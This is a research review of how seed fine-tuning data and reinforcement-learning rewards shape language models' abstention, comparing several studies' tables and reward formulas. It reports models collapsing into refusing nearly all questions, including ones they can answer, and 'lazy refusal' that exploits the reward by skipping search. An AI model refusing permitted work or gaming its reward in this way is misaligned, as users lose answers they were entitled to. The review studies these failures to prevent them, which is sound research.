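Reinforcement learning alone closed most of the gap between noticing missing information and abstaining. Before training, the models abstained on about 40% of the questions where they noticed missing information. Afterwards, DeepSeek abstained on 81% of them and Qwen on 92%. (Qwen's noticing rate is 69.4% in the table but 77.8% in the running text, which would lower the 92% to 82%.) Training without a seed had little effect on solvable problems. On 450 hard competition problems, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose by about half a percentage point for Qwen and one point for DeepSeek.

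The models did equally well without any training when instructed to check first that they had all the necessary information and to say so if they did not. With this instruction, DeepSeek abstained exactly as often as it did after reinforcement learning, and Qwen abstained slightly more often. A run that combined the instruction with reinforcement learning would have been a useful comparison for the seeded runs.

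With the full method, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap. The format makes this almost automatic, because the model has to end its reasoning right after the verdict "unanswerable" and so can't go on to invent a premise. The reward reinforces this by giving the model 3 points for abstaining after that verdict on an unanswerable question, but only 1 for answering anyway.

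For DeepSeek, though, abstaining more often after noticing a gap explains only a third of the full method's advantage over reinforcement learning alone. If the model trained with reinforcement learning alone had abstained every time it noticed a gap, its abstention rate would have risen from 52.7% to 64.7%. The other 24 points came from noticing more gaps. A required check for missing information could well help a model find gaps, but it also makes the model write down gaps it might otherwise have noticed without mentioning, and the judge could count only what the model wrote.

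Gu and colleagues did not apply the verdict format and its rewards without fine-tuning first, which would have been the most direct test of how much the seed contributed. Because the system prompt described the format in full, models of this size might have followed it often enough to learn from the reward without the seed.

The other rows set looser bounds. Adding both a seed without verdicts and the length reward raised abstention over reinforcement learning alone by 8 points for DeepSeek and 6 for Qwen. Some of that may be due to the length reward, which added 9 points for DeepSeek and 5 for Qwen in the verdict runs. Switching from that setup to the full method added another 27 points for DeepSeek but only 3 for Qwen. That step changed the seed, the system prompt and two parts of the reward at once. The seed may have been essential to DeepSeek's improvement, but these runs can't separate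 its effect from those of the other changes.

Gu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the three random seeds behind their averages changed only the sampling at test time. When training with reinforcement learning alone, they let DeepSeek write up to 16,384 tokens per reply, twice the limit in the verdict runs. These factors could easily explain a difference of a few points between rows, but they are much less likely to explain DeepSeek's rise from 61.1% to 88.5%.

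### The price of an early verdict

The seed's effect on false refusals is clearer. After fine-tuning on verdicts alone, DeepSeek refused 11.1% of answerable questions and Qwen 23.2%, though neither had refused any before. Reinforcement learning cut these rates to 5.9% and 4.1%, still well above the 1% or less after reinforcement learning alone. The length reward then raised them slightly.

The remaining false refusals probably come from the seed or from the format itself, because the extra rewards don't explain the difference. The format and consistency rewards add the same 2 points whether the model answers or abstains, as long as its final reply agrees with the verdict.

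Accuracy fell as well. The published accuracy figures appear to cover only the questions a model attempted, since Qwen scored 89.0% after the seed while answering only 76.8% of questions. If so, DeepSeek solved about 80% of all answerable questions after the full method and 90% after reinforcement learning alone, while Qwen solved 88% and 95%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If a missed abstention and a false refusal are equally bad, the full method makes fewer mistakes in total than reinforcement learning alone when more than about 16% of questions are unanswerable for DeepSeek, and more than about 33% for Qwen. Gu and colleagues have medical advice in mind, where an invented premise can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal, which would shift the balance towards their method.

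The full method also greatly reduced computation. Replies to unanswerable questions averaged about 350 tokens in both models, compared with 1,765 for DeepSeek and 1,200 for Qwen after reinforcement learning alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues sought the same reduction through the reward, without a seed or a fixed format. Their models' reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and the models could still detect a gap at any point.

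That freedom matters when a gap is hard to see. A model can tell from one reading that the pizza problem leaves out the number of slices, but it may have to attempt the restaurant-price puzzles before it can tell whether anything is missing. A seed that teaches the model to give its verdict before it starts solving would force it to either attempt the solution during the check or guess. Gu and colleagues' training problems, which include altered versions of school maths questions, barely test this part of the design.

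## How seed data can lead to too little or too much abstention

Seed examples help determine how often a model abstains at the start of reinforcement learning, and that rate can be too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without a seed on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained to search Wikipedia before answering. They tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions each take several searches.

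In one example from this study, the model must find the length, in miles, of the highways in the city where the Yongle Emperor greeted the recipient of an edict. After training, it worked out that the city was Nanjing and found the density of the highways, but not their total length. It considered estimating the length from the density, then replied "not enough information". The test questions all have answers, so a refusal means that the search failed or the model gave up.

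In half of the experiments, the researchers started reinforcement learning directly from the instruct model. In the other half, they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked searches written by gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. An appendix describes these examples as "successful", and the fine-tuned model refused none of the test questions before reinforcement learning. The seed data therefore almost certainly contained no refusals.

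The first four rows below vary the share of unanswerable questions in training. The other rows use a fixed reward for refusing, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Each cell gives the percentage of test questions the model got right, followed by the percentage it refused.

| Training | RL alone | Seed, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| No unanswerable questions | 47.2 / 0.5 | 54.4 / 0.2 |
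| 10% unanswerable | 48.3 / 6.0 | 54.5 / 0.1 |
| 20% unanswerable | 42.5 / 29.3 | 55.1 / 0.4 |
| 30% unanswerable | 30.5 / 52.2 | 55.7 / 1.8 |
| Refusing earns 0 | 49.3 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 1.2 |
| Refusing earns 0.05 | 0 / 99.9 | – |
| Refusing earns 0.1 | 0 / 99.9 | – |
| Refusing earns 0.2 | 0 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 23.9 |
| Refusing earns 0.4 | – | 46.9 / 33.8 |
| Refusing earns 0.6 | – | 43.8 / 42.1 |
| Refusing earns 0.8 | – | 42.6 / 44.1 |

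The first and fifth rows are for nominally the same training, since neither rewards refusing. Their results differ by up to 2 points, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table may be due to chance.

### Too little abstention after a seed of answers

When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the unseeded model refused more than half of the test questions, and its share of correct answers fell by 17 percentage points. The seeded model refused 1.8% and lost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded model had become persistently overconfident and did not learn from the unanswerable questions in its training.

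Their test contains no unanswerable questions, so it can't establish that. A model that had learned to refuse only the right questions would also refuse very few of these. The seeded model still answered 42.5% of the test questions incorrectly, so it hadn't learned to refuse whenever it couldn't answer a question correctly. Testing it on a few hundred unanswerable questions would show whether it had learned to recognise them.

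The difference between the two models may come from how accurately they could answer. If 30% of the training questions are unanswerable and the reward counts a refusal on those as correct, always abstaining earns more than always answering when the model solves fewer than 43% of the answerable ones. The training questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. On the test sets for those two datasets, the seeded model averaged about 45% before reinforcement learning, while the unseeded model averaged about 40% even after training without unanswerable questions.

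These scores are only a rough guide, because the researchers removed the easiest and hardest questions from the training data. At a 20% share, the limit is 25%, so the same explanation holds only if the unseeded model was much less accurate early in training than at the end. That is plausible for a model still learning to use a search tool, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the unseeded model's accuracy before training.

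### When a small reward for refusing takes over

The fixed-reward results are more extreme. With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, answering has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. Yet the unseeded model refused 99.9% of the test questions, for an average reward of about 0.05. When trained with no reward for refusing, it answered about half of them correctly, which would have earned an average of about 0.49 here.

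GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain this, because in a group with only refusals and wrong answers, a reward of 0.05 for refusing has the same effect as a reward of 0.9. The seed makes the model better at answering, so fewer groups have no correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about 44% of its groups of 16 have no correct answer. At 50%, only about 1 group in 65,000 has none.

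Refusing is also much easier than answering, because a model can refuse immediately, while an answer may take up to 20 rounds of searching. The model can therefore learn to refuse instead of searching, which Zhang and colleagues call "lazy refusal". If the seed data teaches the model to search, searching can earn reward from the start of reinforcement learning.

This explanation of the measured refusal rates is an inference. Training on the seed data taught the model to search and also lowered its starting refusal rate to about zero. Either change could have protected the model from collapse, and no run tested them separately.

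The seeded model also complicates the argument that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour the model never samples. It refused none of the test questions before reinforcement learning, but with a reward of 0.2 it learned to refuse 23.9%. It must have refused occasionally during training. Each update used 4,096 replies, so even a refusal rate of 0.03% would give about one per update. The prompt permitted refusals throughout, and the researchers kept the model's output varied by holding its entropy above a minimum.

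Refusals also made the seeded model more reliable. With no reward for refusing, 56% of its attempted answers were correct, compared with 65% at a reward of 0.2 and 75% at 0.6. At a reward of 0.8, the model still answered 56% of the questions, although it would have earned slightly more by refusing them all. This may be because training also rewarded it for citing documents that supported its answer, which encouraged it to keep searching.

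### Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answers-only data with mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples were refusals written by the larger model. They used fine-tuning alone for this test.

| Refusals in the examples (%) | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
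| 10 | 52.5 | 10.9 | 36.6 | 59.3 |
| 20 | 51.2 | 13.1 | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| 30 | 50.5 | 10.7 | 38.8 | 57.0 |

At a 10% share, wrong answers fell by 10.4 points and correct answers by only 0.5, so nearly all of the refusals replaced errors. The researchers treat the low refusal rates as a failure to learn when to abstain, but this trade-off is much better than the one Jha and colleagues got by putting "I don't know" in a random 30% of their seed examples.

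Tripling the share of refusals in the seed data barely changed how often the model refused. This suggests that it learned to refuse in certain situations and did not simply copy that share. It didn't always refuse harder questions more often. With 10% refusals in the data, the model refused 22.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 5.8% of MuSiQue questions, which it answered correctly much less often.

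Zhang and colleagues never applied reinforcement learning to these models, so their comparison of seeded and unseeded training only tests a seed without abstentions. Starting reinforcement learning from the 10% mixture would have shown whether a modest number of refusals improves abstention or brings back the collapse.

Other studies give only indirect evidence about the right proportion. *Abstain-R1* used about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its seed to reduce the risk of biasing the model towards one kind of reply. The seed raised abstention without increasing false refusals overall, but the paper didn't test other proportions. Jha and colleagues compared random labels with labels based on wrong answers, which left Granite abstaining about 60% of the time after fine-tuning. Those two seeds differed both in how many questions were labelled "I don't know" and in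 which ones.

### A reward that adjusts to the model

Zhang and colleagues propose preventing collapse by changing the reward instead of the seed. They first estimate $p$, the chance that a model trained without any reward for abstaining answers a given question correctly. The basic reward for refusing that question is

$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

with very low values of $p$ raised to 0.05. The "courage" setting $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make refusing less attractive. At $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing earns about 0.45 on a question with a 5% chance of success and about 0.13 on one with a 50% chance. The break-even point is a chance of about 25%.

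The second part of the method sets a target refusal rate equal to the average of these basic rewards across a batch. If the model refuses more often than the target, the reward for refusing falls, reaching −1 when the model refuses everything. If it refuses less often, the reward rises, up to a maximum of +1. The researchers smooth these adjustments to reduce the effect of random fluctuations.

It matters that the reward for refusing can go below zero because, in a group of refusals and wrong answers, GRPO's update reverses direction only if that reward is negative. The correction also has to act early, before groups contain nothing but refusals.

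Without a seed, the model trained with the adaptive reward at $\gamma = 0.2$ refused 24.6% of the time and answered correctly 45.9% of the time. With the seed, it refused 19.2% of the time and answered correctly 52.9% of the time. The seeded model was also right more often when it answered, 66% of the time compared with 59%, but it was already more accurate when refusals earned no reward. The seed therefore improved the results, but the adaptive reward was enough to prevent collapse without it.

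This method needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate $p$, and the best value of $\gamma$ depends on the data. Without seeding and with $\gamma = 1$, the model refused 36% of questions and was right on only 47.5% of those it answered, slightly worse than when refusals earned no reward.

### Why a model may not recover from abstaining

Che and colleagues also work out when abstention is likely to take over. In their analysis, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, the reward and the drift penalty together push $v$, the log-odds of answering, by

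$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the probability of answering, $v_0$ the starting value of $v$ and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. The factors in front weaken both forces as the model stops answering, but the part in brackets determines the direction.

That direction can be wrong for easy questions if they share $v$ with hard ones. With $\lambda = 4.5$, answering an easy question with a 95% chance of success earns 0.725 on average, while answering a hard one with a 25% chance loses 3.125. If 20% of the questions are easy and 80% are hard, always answering loses about 2.4 per question. If $v$ controls how often the model answers both kinds, training lowers $v$, and the model stops answering the easy questions too.

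The collapse therefore depends on three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- Different questions share a limited internal signal that determines whether the model answers.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

Within the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

The drift penalty eventually stops the decline, but far too late to be useful. In one example with $\beta = 0.01$, the probability of answering settles at around $10^{-13}$. The penalty stays bounded even if the model always abstains, because the original model occasionally abstained too. A penalty that measures the distance in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, would work better because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

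The average reward can hide excessive abstention. If answering loses reward on average, the average reward rises towards zero as the model abstains more, so the training curve looks like an improvement. To detect this, researchers would need to track how often the model answers questions it can solve.

The proof's main result concerns a gate that reads one signal and has four adjustable parameters, a much simpler system than a language model. Che and colleagues extend the result to full replies, but only if separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for both, so the proof doesn't cover it, and evidence that it behaves the same way has to come from experiments.

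### Collapse in full language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. The model answered correctly 15–35% of the time on about 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Each reply had to start with one of two single-token symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each choice.

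They then measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 separate questions that it could reliably answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a control run with the same questions, randomness and drift penalty, but no reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. Training the model to abstain on hard questions had therefore caused it to abstain on easy ones too.

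After 8,000 updates, the reward's gradient in the collapsed model was exactly zero on the questions checked, and the drift penalty's gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$. The reward's gradient in the control was 108. This is direct evidence that both gradients vanish together in a real model, at least when abstaining is a single choice at the start of the reply.

The larger model is especially relevant to seeding because it began by abstaining often. When the prompt offered the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. Its median probability of answering still collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 more. It began to recover between updates 6,310 and 7,943, and by the end the median was back at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. The control started at the same rate and was answering 93% of the time after ten updates.

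There was only one run of the larger model, and its early abstentions came from the prompt, not from seed examples. But it is the best available evidence of what could happen after a seed that makes abstention common. The same starting abstention rate led to almost total abstention under one reward signal and almost none under the other. A training run of a few hundred updates would have ended long before the recovery.

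The researchers also did not test free-form abstentions in these runs. All the models came from one family, and the researchers designed the mixture of questions so that answering every question would lose reward.

### How GRPO changes the outcome

The full-model experiments did not use GRPO, but Che and colleagues analysed it separately and found that it changes the effective penalty once answers become rare. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty $\lambda$. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards answering if more than half of its rare answers are right, and towards abstaining otherwise.

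Experiments that trained only a small gate on top of a frozen language model confirmed this. The result suggests that if a seed makes a model abstain almost every time, GRPO should gradually bring back answers to questions on which the model's accuracy is above 50%. Below 50%, GRPO should make answers even rarer, even with a much lower penalty for errors. No one has tested this prediction on a seeded model.

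Discarding groups of replies with identical rewards, as *DAPO* does, doesn't solve the problem. It makes each update more useful, but the model has to produce more replies to fill a batch. Che and colleagues calculate that the reward's average push per sampled reply stays exactly the same. The same number of replies also produces fewer updates, which reduces the total drift penalty because it applies once per update.

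### Removing the choice to abstain

Another way to prevent collapse is to take abstention out of training. Che and colleagues had the model answer every question while a small additional component learned to estimate the chance $c$ that the answer was right. The system abstains only in use, when that estimate falls below a chosen threshold. The training reward was

$$2Y + 1-(Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

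The first term is necessary because the rest can reward bad answers. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would earn 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence would earn 1. With the first term, the first model earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1.

At the chosen threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 47% of the questions at the start and about 79% at the end, while its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions with 94% accuracy.

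This approach needs no seed examples of abstention, and it suits gaps in a model's knowledge particularly well. But when a question has a missing premise, the user can't tell from a low confidence score what is missing. A model would still have to learn separately to point that out, and seed examples are a good way to teach it.

### The early abstention trap

*KARL* reports a similar collapse with ordinary written abstentions. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose early in training and accuracy fell. When each update used only 64 questions, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. With larger batches, Llama did not collapse completely, but it finished with 53.6% abstentions and fewer correct answers than before training.

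*KARL* attributes the collapse to groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, which always favour abstaining. The researchers counted these groups in the untrained models' replies and observed the collapse directly, but they inferred that the groups caused it. Their remedy supports this inference.

Very similar training doesn't always collapse. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with the same ternary reward, batch size and group size, and the model still answered most questions after 20 updates. Their questions came from CRAG, and their prompts were long enough to include CRAG's web pages.

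The first of Che and colleagues' conditions may explain the difference. Before training, Llama got 38.7% of Natural Questions right and abstained on 6%, so it could have got at most 44.7% right by answering everything, which would have lost points on average under this reward. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the same model got about half the questions right with CRAG's web pages, so answering everything would roughly have broken even.

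But that condition isn't enough to cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer from memory, it initially got only 31% of questions right and ended up abstaining on 66%, not 100%.

Pan and colleagues also adjusted GRPO by adding $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong answers and one abstention, this raises the abstention's advantage from about +0.44 to +0.87. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, it lowers the advantage from −0.44 to −0.87. The change improved their abstention score on 17 of *AbstentionBench*'s 31 subsets, but they ran each version only once, and an adjustment 0.3 times as large made both abstention and accuracy collapse.

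Their method strengthens abstention most when every attempt in a group is wrong, which is where *KARL* locates the trap. This did no obvious harm, possibly because training was short and used easier questions.

### Learning to answer without forgetting how to abstain

*KARL* avoids this problem by postponing most of the pressure to abstain. When at least one of the eight replies in a group is correct, its main reward gives +1 to correct answers and −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. When none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1.

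In the first stage, half of the questions use the main reward and the other half use a binary reward, which gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score. Groups in the binary half that contain no correct answer therefore have no effect on training, so the model can get better at answering without being pushed to abstain. In the second stage, every question uses the main reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

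The table shows what happened to Llama on Natural Questions when the researchers changed the first stage.

| Training | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Ternary reward throughout | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| First stage: main reward only | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| First stage: half binary | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| First stage: binary only | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |

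The last row is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can fail because a model never samples an abstention. The binary first stage removed abstention completely. The second stage strongly rewarded abstaining whenever every answer in a group was wrong, but the model never abstained again, and *KARL* reports that no abstentions appeared in the sampled replies. Unlike in Jha and colleagues' MATH experiment, the reward clearly favoured abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer, so a weak incentive can't explain the result.

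Zhang and colleagues' seeded model also abstained on none of the test questions at first, but it later learned to abstain. The two models' abstention rates may not have been equally low. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward actively discourages abstention in every group that contains a correct answer, while fine-tuning on answers does not contrast abstentions with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also kept the model's replies varied and trained on about 400,000 sampled replies, compared with roughly 77,000 in the second stage of *KARL*.

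Fine-tuning on answers can still remove abstention from ordinary use. *KARL* fine-tuned both models on the correct answers to Natural Questions, and abstention fell to 0% on all four of its factual test sets. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen abstained on 32.5% of Natural Questions. *KARL* did not follow this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether abstention would have returned.

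These results suggest that seed data should teach the model to answer well while still including some abstentions, which would be the supervised equivalent of the half-binary first stage. The difficulty of the questions also matters. When *KARL* used training questions that Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time, the final model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong, because training included too few failures to teach it when to abstain.

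### How high the starting rate should be

The drift penalty is usually too weak to rule out total abstention, whatever the model's initial abstention rate. Che and colleagues calculated from public benchmark results that ruling it out takes a coefficient of at least 0.041 if the model initially abstains 0.1% of the time, and at least 0.139 if it abstains 20% of the time. Common settings range from 0.001 to 0.05.

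The starting rate has a greater effect on speed. According to their formula, a model that abstains 20% of the time is pushed about 160 times as strongly as one that abstains 0.1% of the time, all else being equal. The stronger push helps if the reward trains the model to abstain on the right questions. If the reward favours abstaining on everything, the same seed makes the model collapse into doing so sooner.

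If the model abstains more often when reinforcement learning starts, there are also more false refusals to correct, as happened after Gu and colleagues' fine-tuning on verdicts. Correcting them depends on the model still attempting those questions and often getting them right. Seed data with few abstentions but good worked answers may therefore be safer than data that makes abstention very common, though this is an inference from separate experiments.

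Applying the same reinforcement learning to Zhang and colleagues' models fine-tuned with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% refusals would be a good test of how the composition of seed data affects later abstention. The test would need to include both answerable and unanswerable questions and record how often each model abstained during training as well as at the end.
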